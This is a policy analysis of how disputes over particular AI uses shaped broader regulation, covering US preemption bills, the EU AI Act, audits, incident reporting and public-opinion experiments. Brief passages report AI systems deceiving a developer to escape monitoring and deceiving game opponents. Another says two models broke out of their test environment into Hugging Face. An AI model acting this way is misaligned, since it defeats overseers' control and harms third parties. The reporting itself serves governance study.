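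The line between development and use is also hard to apply. In the Future of Privacy Forum's example of chatbot laws, a rule on how a company offers its chatbot to the public would probably survive, but a rule requiring the company to retrain or test the model before release might not. Colorado's new act raises a similar problem because it makes developers describe their training data to customers who use the software for hiring or lending. A court could see that as a rule about using the software or about developing it.

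Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption over the next seven weeks. Their revised bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would override state rules only on disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting, and only where these concern catastrophic risks. It would expressly let states protect minors, enforce civil rights and privacy laws against companies that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft over preemption but backed the new bill, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*.

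The federal duties became stronger. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days, with renewals. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model on such grounds. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring would count as a safety incident in some circumstances, a provision the June draft lacked.

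The bill would still restrict state frontier laws more than its narrower scope suggests. Its section on state laws has no expiry date, unlike the June draft's. That section also protects every company that builds an AI model, while the federal duties on safety frameworks and yearly audits apply only to developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Under the bill, neither California nor the federal government could require a safety framework from a company below those limits. The bill bars state laws that impose "new" obligations, so California might argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because the law is already in force. A court might well reject that argument because the sponsors plainly wanted one national standard.

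### What is left at the end of 2026

The administration kept targeting state laws on AI discrimination while the House worked on frontier models. In July, it issued a proposal against state AI laws on ideological grounds. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that the proposal names Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which Colorado had repealed two months earlier.

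Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate bill on catastrophic risks. Stan reported in September that their draft would override state AI laws and let a company go to federal court to challenge a government decision to block its model. The senators disagreed over who should run the safety tests, and had published no text. Cruz told Everett and Gold that his committee could take up a bill only in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

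These are the laws that each proposal would override:

| Proposal | Discrimination laws | Child-safety laws | Laws on developing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 (ten years) | Overridden | Overridden if specific to AI | Overridden |
| Cruz and Blackburn's version, June 2025 (five years) | Overridden | Exempt | Overridden |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Open to federal lawsuits, with Colorado as the example | Exempt from the law it requests | Open to federal lawsuits |
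| White House framework, March 2026 | Overridden in part, by shielding developers from liability for third parties | General child-protection laws kept | Overridden |
| House draft, June 2026 (three years) | Kept unless they regulate development | Kept unless they regulate development | Overridden, with federal duties for frontier developers |
| Administration's proposal, July 2026 | Targeted, with Colorado named | Unclear | Unclear |
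| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Kept | Kept | Overridden on catastrophic risk, with federal duties instead |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Terms unpublished | Terms unpublished | Terms unpublished |

Congress had passed none of them by 5 December. The FRONTIER Act has been with House committees since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and will lapse in January unless it passes first. SB 53 remains in force, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January.

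### Did discrimination laws bring on preemption?

The campaign would be a clear case of backlash if dislike of Colorado's law had driven it and put SB 53 at risk along the way. The December order supports this reading, since its only example of a bad state law is Colorado's, and the White House chose to keep that example when it dropped California's. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the same act. The July proposal suggests that Colorado's law had become useful as a symbol, since by then there was nothing left to override.

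The timing does not fit so well. OpenAI was already arguing against a patchwork of state laws in August 2024, when it opposed a frontier-model bill. In 2025, supporters of the moratorium also mostly gave other reasons. Cruz said that separate state rules would impede market growth. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said that the United States could not compete with China under conflicting state rules, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called a single standard a matter of national security. None of the three mentioned discrimination laws in the remarks StateScoop quotes or summarises.

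Politicians may not state their real motives. In Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the March framework "payback" to technology companies that had supported the president. The companies wanted preemption, but that does not prove there was a bargain.

Compliance costs are a weaker argument for preempting frontier laws than for preempting other state laws. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue, and New York's law is so similar that following both should add little work. Start-ups have more reason to complain about laws like California's on training data, which applies to companies of any size. A federal standard as strict as California's would also solve the problem of differing state laws, but according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate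 AI* (2026), the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. National security is a better reason for federal regulation, since frontier models may help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons, and states have no intelligence agencies to judge those risks.

The House bills are the strongest evidence against the backlash theory. Both left civil rights laws in place and overrode the frontier laws, whereas a preemption bill motivated mainly by concern about discrimination laws should have overridden those first. Trahan's need for Democratic support partly explains this, but Obernolte and two other Republicans backed the same text.

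In February 2026, the White House also told Utah's Republican legislators that it objected to a bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans. The bill had nothing like Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination, so dislike of that duty cannot explain the objection.

A federal campaign for preemption would therefore very probably have happened even without Colorado's law. The discrimination dispute gave the president an example that appealed to his supporters, and it may have influenced the timing and tone of the December order, but it does little to explain why SB 53 is at risk. Rules on training and testing a model apply to the same product wherever a company sells it, so even legislators who favour regulation tend to see them as a federal matter. A state can more easily defend a rule on how a local employer uses software, especially if the rule rests on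 older civil rights law.

How much safety regulation could be lost also depends on which proposal succeeds. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state safety rules without replacing them. The FRONTIER Act would take power from California but add independent audits and a federal power to stop a dangerous model, neither of which SB 53 provides.

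## What the cases share and where they differ

The eight cases moved at very different speeds. The EU banned nudifier tools seven months after the Grok scandal. Congress took 36 years to go from the sickle cell screening laws to a ban on genetic discrimination, and that ban is still narrow. The table uses the clearest link in each case. Its last column applies the four questions for identifying a spillover, on citation, wording, timing and whether the rule would have come anyway.

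| Trigger | Broad rule | Time | Form of spillover | What carried over | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House hearings on credit bureaus, 1968 | US Privacy Act, 1974 | 6 years | Borrowed text, loosely | Rights to see and correct records | Moderate: senators cited the dispute, but Watergate explains the timing |
| Compulsory sickle cell tests, 1970–72 | None in federal law | 36 years to GINA, a narrow law | Borrowed text, in one state | Genetic information as a protected trait in Colorado's 2024 act | Weak: one item in a list |
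| COMPAS investigation, 2016 | New York City's Local Law 49, 2018 | Under 2 years | People and organisations | Concern about unequal errors | Strong: the sponsor credited the investigation |
| Reports on Clearview AI, 2020 | EU AI Act, 2024 | 4½ years | Listed use | Ban on scraping faces | Strong for the ban, weak for the Act as a whole |
| Report on Amazon's hiring tool, 2018 | Colorado's act of 2024 | 5½ years | Borrowed text from credit and EU law | Little from the hiring dispute itself | Weak: the act mentions no controversy |
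| Grok's sexualised images, 2025 | Amended AI Act, 2026 | 7 months | Listed use | Ban on nudifier tools | Strong: the ban was missing from the earlier proposal |
| Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | EU AI Act, 2024 | 20 months | New chapter in a pending bill | Duties on general-purpose models | Strong for the content, though governments had agreed on weaker rules |
| Colorado's act of 2024 | Executive order on state AI laws, 2025 | 19 months | Backlash | Colorado as the example of a bad law | Moderate at best: supporters of preemption mostly gave other reasons |

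The times depend on which event counts as the trigger. For example, starting the face recognition case with San Francisco's ban would add eight months. The table omits the frontier-model laws of California and New York because no dispute over a single use prompted them.

Most of the strong evidence concerns how controversies affect what a rule contains. The controversies over Clearview, ChatGPT and Grok each changed a law that the EU was already writing or amending. New York City is the only case where a controversy probably brought a broad rule into existence, and the council removed all of the rule's duties before passing it.

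### What helps a controversy spread

Controversies spilled over into broad AI regulation fastest where a broad bill was already under way. EU legislators could add a ban on nudifiers to a package they wanted to pass for other reasons, and duties on models to an Act that governments wanted before an election. But the bill also needs majority support. Senator Blackburn put popular child-safety rules into a draft of nearly 300 pages, which Congress has not passed.

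A legal device that drafters can copy affects a rule's content more than its chances of passing. Colorado's 2024 act gave people a right to the "principal reasons" for a refusal, 48 years after Congress gave rejected borrowers a similar right, and no scandal in Colorado prompted the copying. GINA is an exception, because Congress has had this tested text on genetic discrimination since 2008 and has not extended it even to life insurance. The European Parliament seems to have based its scraping ban on what Clearview did, without an older rule to copy.

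Victims with simple stories help to pass laws, but those laws are often narrow. Elliston Berry's case led to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove images like the ones made of her but does not regulate the software that makes them. Legislators who draft a law around one person's experience have little reason to cover anything else. No individual victim prompted the duties on general-purpose models. The same is true of the scraping ban, because Clearview had copied the photographs of millions of people, most of whom never knew.

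Organised campaigners are most effective when they bring a draft text. The ACLU had a model surveillance ordinance before San Francisco took up face recognition, and the European Parliament's negotiators added a ban on predicting crime a month after a coalition asked for one. Opponents also organise, and police unions and conservative groups have spent money lobbying against American face recognition bans, according to *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024). The EU's ban on social scoring is an exception, since it seems to have come more from inaccurate press reports about China and an expert group's advice than from a campaign.

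Opposition is often weak because sponsors have made concessions. New York's council passed Local Law 49 unanimously only after its sponsor had dropped every duty in his first draft. Even with weak opposition, a bill can stall. The Senate has twice passed the DEFIANCE Act on sexual deepfakes, but the House has never voted on it. Strong opposition can also succeed after a law passes. Colorado's legislators passed the 2024 act despite business objections, then repealed it before anyone had to comply.

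### Why genetic and American face recognition rules spread less than credit rules

Credit rules spread partly because their remedies can be applied to any kind of record. Any organisation that keeps records, whether of debts or school grades, can tell people about them and correct mistakes. GINA, by contrast, ties its bans to a definition of genetic information. Its supporters also argued that genes differ from other health information, and legislators who accept that argument have no reason to extend the bans to anything else.

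American cities mostly responded to face recognition by banning or restricting it in their own departments, and a ban is harder to adapt to other uses of AI than a notice requirement. A ban on police scanning crowds, for example, contains nothing that a hiring law could use. The part of San Francisco's ordinance that could apply to other technologies was the requirement that the board approve surveillance tools, which was older and broader than the ban. Cities also have no authority over federal agencies, and Congress, which does, passed no law restricting their use of face recognition.

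Both controversies had more effect on general regulation in the EU, which already had general laws, or a general bill, with lists that drafters could extend. Drafters added genetic data to the GDPR's special categories and face scraping to the AI Act's banned practices. The complaints were much the same on both sides of the Atlantic, which suggests that the available legislation mattered more than the nature of the controversy. But the comparison covers only two subjects, and Europe also had a longer tradition of general data protection.

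Credit reporting rules have also had more time to spread. The federal rules date from 1970, GINA from 2008 and San Francisco's ban from 2019. Colorado took almost five decades to borrow from credit law, so the younger rules may still spread.

### Experiments on judging other systems by one failure

A controversy could also spread through public opinion if people who hear about one faulty system come to distrust other systems. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested this in 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants.

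In one study, 205 people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Half of them read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half read that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm or another person was to make mistakes in the same job in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

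That gap is 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary), which is fairly small. With other stories, the gap was nearly the same in a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans (0.35) and among 202 people with a background in technology (0.34). In the remaining studies, it ranged from about 0.3 to 1.0.

The researchers attribute the gap in expected mistakes to people thinking that algorithms are all alike. In one study, 502 participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another than people doing the same work are (5.60 against 4.46), and this difference statistically accounted for most of the gap. Knowing more about AI did not reduce the effect.

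Two changes to the story removed the expectation that an algorithm would fail more often than a person. In a study of 403 people, some participants also read that states use different contractors, whose algorithms have little in common. They expected the algorithm and the person to fail about equally often. In another study, of 304 people, some read that the second algorithm would only assist a person who made the final decision. They rated the risk of mistakes at 4.30, compared with ratings of 5.39 for an algorithm deciding alone and 4.60 for a person.

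Participants who had read about a faulty algorithm also said they were less willing to apply for a benefit or service themselves than those who had read about a person's mistakes, by 0.27 to 0.55 standard deviations.

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (*The AI Double Standard*, 2024) studied immoral behaviour instead of mistakes. In their first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind with its work, and in the other it followed normal procedure. Participants then rated how likely chatbot assistants, or human assistants, were to act immorally in general.

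On the seven-point scale, chatbots received an average rating of 3.93 after the misconduct and 2.74 without it, while human assistants received 3.49 and 2.67. The misconduct explained about 13% of the variation in ratings, after allowing for the other factors. Its effect was slightly larger for chatbots, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The double standard in the paper's title appeared only in the second experiment, which had 684 participants. This time the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. A misbehaving AI raised the rating for all AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, while a misbehaving human hardly affected the rating for all humans (4.05 and 4.15). This asymmetry explained about 4% of the variation.

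Participants still thought AIs less likely to act immorally than humans, so "double standard" describes the change in the ratings, not their level. The researchers had also named the assistant, widened the group and asked everyone about both AIs and humans, so the experiment cannot show which of these changes made the spillover to humans disappear.

Together the two papers make it plausible that a scandal over one use of AI leaves people more open to broader rules. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes another experiment, in which people who had used one poor algorithm became less willing to use unrelated ones.

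But these studies measured expectations, trust and willingness to use a system, not support for laws. Someone who expects a benefits algorithm to fail may want the government to regulate it, want it scrapped, or just not apply. In Longoni and colleagues' studies, the second system did nearly the same job as the first, so the results are weak evidence of whether a scandal over benefits would turn people against hiring software. Participants also answered soon after reading a short text, whereas a law may take years.

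Both teams recruited mainly Americans, and the United States has few broad AI rules. If the tendency to generalise is as common as the experiments suggest, it evidently does not produce such rules by itself.

The finding on human oversight is the most relevant to drafters. Many rules apply only to decisions that software makes alone, or promise a review by a person, and the public may find this reassuring. But participants only read that a person would have the final say, and the study did not test whether that person would catch mistakes. An agency could therefore reassure the public with an official who approves every score, a risk Bygrave warned about in 2000.

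### Rival explanations

Most of the broad rules may well have been coming anyway. The Commission's president had promised AI legislation before the Clearview story broke, and California and New York regulated frontier models without a scandal over any one use. The controversies seem to have had more influence on the rules' details, since the AI Act would probably not prohibit scraping faces if no company had become notorious for it.

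People easily give a famous event too much credit for a policy that followed it. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the world's top player of the board game Go at a match in China. Two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that spurred the American space programme. But Boine points out in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* that many countries were publishing AI strategies at the time, and that Canada had done so in March, before the match. The match may have affected the plan's timing or ambition, but China would probably have published some kind of plan without it.

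Boine also argues that such stories influence policy whether or not they are accurate, because officials act on them. The EU's social scoring ban fits this argument.

Advocates may also pick a controversy to promote a bill they have already prepared. Campaigners for GINA relied heavily on the Burlington Northern case, which became public about five years after the first separate bills on genetic discrimination. Shaffer Shane argues that people create controversies rather than simply find them. The dispute over Twitter's cropping algorithm spread because the original test was easy to copy, and people tried it with characters from *The Simpsons*.

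Several of the other controversies also began as deliberate tests. CBS invented a company to order credit reports, and the ACLU ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's software. Journalists and campaigners therefore partly chose the timing, though this does not make the results false. An event that seems to have caused a bill may have been part of the campaign for it. This objection is fairly weak for Local Law 49, because its sponsor introduced the bill after the COMPAS investigation and named the investigation as his inspiration.

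Selection bias is a harder objection to answer. The eight cases are well known partly because laws followed, and most controversies don't lead to laws. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify the responses to 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-run public database. In 51% of the incidents, those responsible at least made some public statement. Only 7% involved any legal or policy reform, and 6% mentioned compensation.

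The model agreed with human coders on 87% of the actions in a test sample, so a figure as small as 7% is approximate. The 7% also includes policy changes that fall well short of a broad law. The repository relies on news reports and overrepresents prominent cases, so the share for all AI failures is probably lower.

The conditions that seem to favour a spillover may therefore be common among controversies that did not lead to broad rules. The controversy over Twitter's cropping algorithm was easy to explain and drew worldwide attention, and hardly anyone defended the algorithm, but apparently no law followed. A proper test would take a sample of controversies, chosen without regard to how they ended, and compare those that led to broad rules with those that did not.

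### Contested algorithms that owners drop without a new law

Many controversies end when the owner withdraws the system. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against particular algorithms around the world. In 24 of them, at least one owner had abandoned the algorithm, usually by choice. Oregon's human services department, for example, dropped a tool for screening reports of child abuse shortly after the Associated Press reported on it.

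Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that governments used on people without their knowledge. Chatbots were also easier to drop than software that a whole benefits office depended on. Lawsuits took years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of work to settle a case over an algorithm that cut home care.

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The most common reason was doubt about whether the system worked, a factor in 31 cases. Criticism or protest by civil society played a part in 26, media investigations in 24 and legal action in 19, and many cases had several reasons. Eighteen of the 61 cases involved new rules, in the form of bans or moratoriums that came before the public body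 had used the technology. Many of these were on face recognition.

Both studies show that a campaign can succeed without any law, which a history of legislation would miss. Neither gives a rate of abandonment, because Johnson and colleagues chose campaigns with enough public documentation and Redden and colleagues searched only for cancelled systems.

Withdrawing an AI system solves less than a law could. Police departments dropped PredPol one after another while the company kept selling to others. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, the company changed its name. An agency that drops a program because it does not work has little reason to warn the next buyer. Johnson and colleagues also found that most owners did not revisit the decisions their algorithms had already influenced, so rejected job applicants, for instance, were not reconsidered.

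A quick withdrawal may also reduce the pressure on legislators to act. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) contrasts self-driving cars with deepfakes. Uber suspended its tests within nine days of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, but nobody can similarly halt the thousands of anonymous people who make fake images. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found a similar pattern in 962 incidents from another database. Incidents with no known developer or user, mostly deepfakes, seemed to create the greatest demand for legislation. Many incidents involving systems that a large technology company had both built and run drew few or no formal responses.

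The evidence for this is thin, because only 48 of the 962 incidents had any formal response on record. The Grok case also counts against it. It was clear which company was responsible, and xAI restricted the feature within weeks, but the EU banned such tools anyway. The EU had an AI bill open at the time, so legislators could add the ban with little extra effort.

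## Whether spillovers help or hinder the governance of general-purpose AI

A law on hiring software or fake nude pictures can work well without changing how companies build the most capable models. A spillover helps the governance of general-purpose AI if it makes four things more likely: developers test their models for severe harms, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons; they report serious incidents; they accept checks by outsiders; and someone has the power to stop them. A spillover can fall short of this standard and still be worthwhile, because the standard leaves out much that mattered in the earlier disputes, such as whether a rejected borrower gets a reason.

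At the end of 2026, the laws on models and the main American bill compare as follows:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | FRONTIER Act (bill in Congress) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for severe harms | Duty for models with systemic risk | Companies publish a method and follow it | Companies publish a method and follow it | Companies publish a method and follow it |
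| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside checks | The Commission can test a model | No duty | No duty | Yearly audits |
| Power to stop a model | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it | No | No | The Commerce Secretary could suspend it |

California and New York wrote their laws without a scandal over a particular use of AI, so testing and reporting requirements evidently do not depend on a spillover. The EU Act, which disputes over particular uses helped to shape, is the only law in force with all four. But its power to recall a model comes from product-safety law, which has long let authorities take dangerous goods off the market. The EU would probably have relied on that law even without the disputes, so they deserve only part of the credit.

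### Legal powers and false reassurance

A law about uses gives a government an office, staff and legal powers, which it can later direct at models. The EU's AI Office can now investigate and fine model developers. It has also opened three channels for information, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, by the Chinese business reporter 高 (2026). The public can complain about violations, companies that build on a model can complain about its developer, and people who work with developers can report wrongdoing in confidence. The third matters most here because outsiders rarely see what happens inside a laboratory.

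In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

The American evidence is weaker. In 1970 Congress told the FTC to enforce the credit reporting law, and in 2025 the FTC ordered chatbot companies to explain how they test for harm to children. But the FTC used a general power to order studies that dates from 1914, so neither the agency nor the power came from the dispute over credit reporting.

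A law can also reassure people about protections that are not yet in force. At the same briefing, Regnier said the AI Act was "fully enforced". That was roughly true of the rules for models, but the duties on high-risk uses will not apply until December 2027. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single contact point.

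In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting on their own outside their test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had negotiated the AI Act for the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. Developers had been required to report serious incidents since August 2025, although lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents of this kind.

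On balance, the EU is better off with the imperfect law. Benifei could complain about a missing report because the Act provided for reports, and by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. That month the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil society groups, on models' capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to Uuk. False reassurance is more dangerous where each company decides for itself whether a law applies, as with New York City's bias audits, because outsiders cannot tell that the law has failed.

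### Coalitions and the conflicts they bring

Disputes over uses also produce allies and bills. The EU, for example, attached its duties on models to an Act that governments already wanted.

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes a way for people who worry mainly about present harms, such as bias, to cooperate with people who worry mainly about more powerful AI in the future. It borrows the idea of an *incompletely theorized agreement* from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people settle on a rule without having to agree on the reasons for it. This suits urgent problems where the underlying disagreement will not be resolved soon. Such agreements helped to produce the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

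Stix and Maas suggest four subjects for AI governance: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, limits on military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and limits on technology that steers people's opinions and behaviour. One group might support the last of these to stop companies from manipulating customers, while the other might support it to prevent a future regime from making its values permanent.

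Stix and Maas also give historical examples. Biologists agreed on shared safety standards for gene splicing at the Asilomar conference in 1975, and informed public debate followed. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003, and Stix and Maas think the field missed a chance to interest politicians in developing the technology responsibly. These are a few selected cases, and the two fields also differed in other ways.

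The defeat of the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025 fits the idea that controversies over particular uses can help the governance of general-purpose AI. The moratorium's opponents were mostly concerned with other issues, but their vote also protected SB 53, California's bill on frontier AI. They only had to agree to reject the moratorium, whereas passing a new law requires agreement on its text.

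Stix and Maas concede that such agreements can break down suddenly because their limits are undefined, and that careless ones may produce only vague principles. The risk of sudden breakdown became visible in 2026, when the White House offered age checks and a children's safety law in return for overriding state AI laws. Child-safety groups could have accepted the offer at their allies' expense, though many disliked it.

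Present harms may also recruit supporters better than distant ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that concern about AI rises when messages mention nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting campaigns. But a voter who worries about chatbots and children may support a chatbot law without supporting broader AI regulation. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) gives such a voter a reason to support broader regulation, because it argues that present harms can worsen other threats to humanity's survival. It describes how this might happen but does not estimate how likely it is.

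The opposite worry is that the burdens of one rule, and the disputes over it, spread to other rules. There is less evidence for this than one might expect. The EU postponed its duties on high-risk uses but kept its duties on models, and the federal campaign against state AI laws would very probably have happened without Colorado's act. A clearer drawback is that a rule attached to a larger bill passes or fails with it. Senator Blackburn's programme for evaluating advanced models, for example, is stuck in her much larger draft.

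### Practice and the competition for attention

Regulators who start with hiring or credit software can make their mistakes while the stakes are fairly low. New York City's law on hiring software, for example, had the weakness that employers could decide for themselves whether it covered them. The frontier-model laws largely avoid this problem by basing coverage on computing power and revenue, which companies cannot easily dispute, though their drafters may not have had New York in mind.

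Experience regulating one kind of harm may teach little about regulating another. A hiring tool makes thousands of decisions, so an auditor can compare its results for men and women within months. A model might help someone make a weapon only once, which would leave too few cases for that kind of comparison.

Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, fears that familiar harms take up the effort that rare and severe ones need. A *black swan* is Nassim Taleb's term for an event with extreme effects that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt argues that well-documented harms, such as racial bias in predicting reoffending, have received significant resources, while risks to critical infrastructure and democratic institutions have received far fewer. He found that the American and European proposals of the time dealt poorly with general-purpose systems, the spread of models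 to people who would misuse them, and damage to social and political institutions.

The EU has since closed much of the first gap, so attention to known harms does not have to exclude other harms. Kolt's evidence is also mostly about what the proposals covered. Legislators might have neglected rare risks in 2022 even without the COMPAS controversy.

Kolt recommends anticipating large-scale harm, using a variety of strategies, choosing strategies that can grow with the technology, experimenting, and giving more weight to the worst outcomes. He wants the strategies to vary so that their failures are unrelated, but if legislators copy one provision into ten laws, a flaw in it will weaken all ten.

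The main experiments on competition for attention test the reverse question, whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not tone. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how serious they would be.

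The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which people thought more likely than extinction whatever they had read. Readers in the second experiment rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, the only result suggesting that the headlines distracted them from those harms. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests and did not reappear in the third and largest experiment.

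One group read only about present harms, so the data could show whether such stories reduce concern about catastrophe, but the article does not report that comparison. The experiments also measured individuals' opinions, whereas Kolt is concerned with what institutions do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)* notes that the results do not show what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Cause and effect are hard to separate in these areas. For example, some critics say that talk of extinction drove investment in AI, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk (2025)* suggests that ChatGPT brought the investment, which then led to more talk of extinction.

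Controversies over particular uses most plausibly compete with general-purpose AI for attention inside the AI Office, which enforces both the Act's bans and its rules on models. A complaint about a fake nude picture involves a victim who is waiting for an answer, but there may be no such person when a developer's safety test is weak. In Congress, the House passed a package on children's online safety in June 2026, and the FRONTIER Act has been in committee since July. This is consistent with children's safety crowding out the FRONTIER Act, but rules for children were also easier to agree on.

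### Which tools work on models

Most of the tools in the earlier cases are designed around a particular use. But a model has abilities before anyone chooses a use for it, and its developer may not know about them. Kolt gives the example of an AI that learned to play the strategy game Diplomacy and unexpectedly learned to deceive its human opponents. In the Hugging Face case, no customer had chosen a use, so rules based on intended purpose would have had little to apply to.

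The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* argues for looking at the setting in which software is used, because an institution always decides who sees the output and who can overrule it. The Dutch benefits scandal fits this argument, since harsh rules and officials caused much of the harm. The argument can also apply to models, because a developer is an institution too. Regulators could make rules about who may run an untested model and whether it can reach the internet.

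The adverse action notice transfers least well to general-purpose AI. It requires a decision about a particular person, and a cyberattack on a hospital involves no such decision, so the patients have no file to correct. The nearest equivalent is the information that EU developers must give to companies building on their models, which helps those companies but not the people harmed.

A bias audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups, but there is no such ratio for dangerous help from a model. Rare failures are also hard to find by sampling. Suppose an auditor sends a model 1,000 requests for help with a weapon and it refuses them all. The auditor can be 95% confident only that the model fails less than about 0.3% of the time. If people make 100,000 such requests a year, it could still comply with nearly 300. Attackers would succeed more often, because they look for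 wording that works. The independent auditor is the part of the bias audit worth keeping, and the FRONTIER Act would require an independent audit every year.

Impact assessments can be adapted to general-purpose AI, but they need changes. A developer cannot list everyone a general model might affect, as an employer can for a hiring tool. The EU's code of practice therefore calls for developers to study particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

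The EU's code is closest to corporate risk management among the kinds of risk regulation that Kaminski distinguishes. Each company that signs the code sets its own risk limit, which can make a political choice look like a technical one.

The code makes an assessment harder to ignore, because a developer must say who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It compares these roles with good practice in other safety-critical industries. That practice probably influenced the rules for models more than the disputes over AI in hiring or policing did.

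Banning a particular use of AI adds little protection against severe harms, since acts such as making a nerve agent are already crimes. The EU's ban on nudifier tools suggests a better design, because it also covers systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. Legislators could write a similar rule about help with weapons. It would be harder to enforce, because only experts can judge laboratory instructions, whereas anyone can recognise a nude picture. Regulators also could not safely publish their evidence.

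Incident reporting transfers best to general-purpose AI, since a report can describe any kind of failure. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines. They found that a reporting system can aim to help people learn from mistakes or to hold companies responsible, but rarely does both well. Companies that expect a fine will not volunteer near misses. American aviation therefore has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. One study estimated that 91% of commercial aircraft collisions with wildlife reach the regulator's reporting systems.

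The rules on models mainly require developers to report serious incidents to authorities that can punish them. Regulators will probably hear about disasters but not about many near misses, which could be the most useful warnings. A separate, confidential channel for reporting near misses would help, and it would work better if the people receiving the reports could not impose fines.

Compute thresholds did not come from disputes over particular uses and would not help with them, since COMPAS and PredPol needed very little computation. Thresholds determine which developers have duties but do not themselves make anyone safer. Their weakness is that a model's abilities do not always grow steadily with computation. Kolt describes a model that went from failing logic and mathematics questions to answering them almost perfectly because it was trained for longer. Some researchers doubt that such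 jumps are real, but a regulator who relies only on a threshold assumes they are rare.

### Would a limited disaster bring better rules?

Some people expect a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, to frighten governments and companies into caution. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a mathematical model to argue that a warning shot alone would not stop a race. Two rivals are competing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Deploying costs *I* and wins a prize worth *V* if the system is safe, which has probability π. If it is not safe, both rivals suffer damage *D*. When the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

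Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

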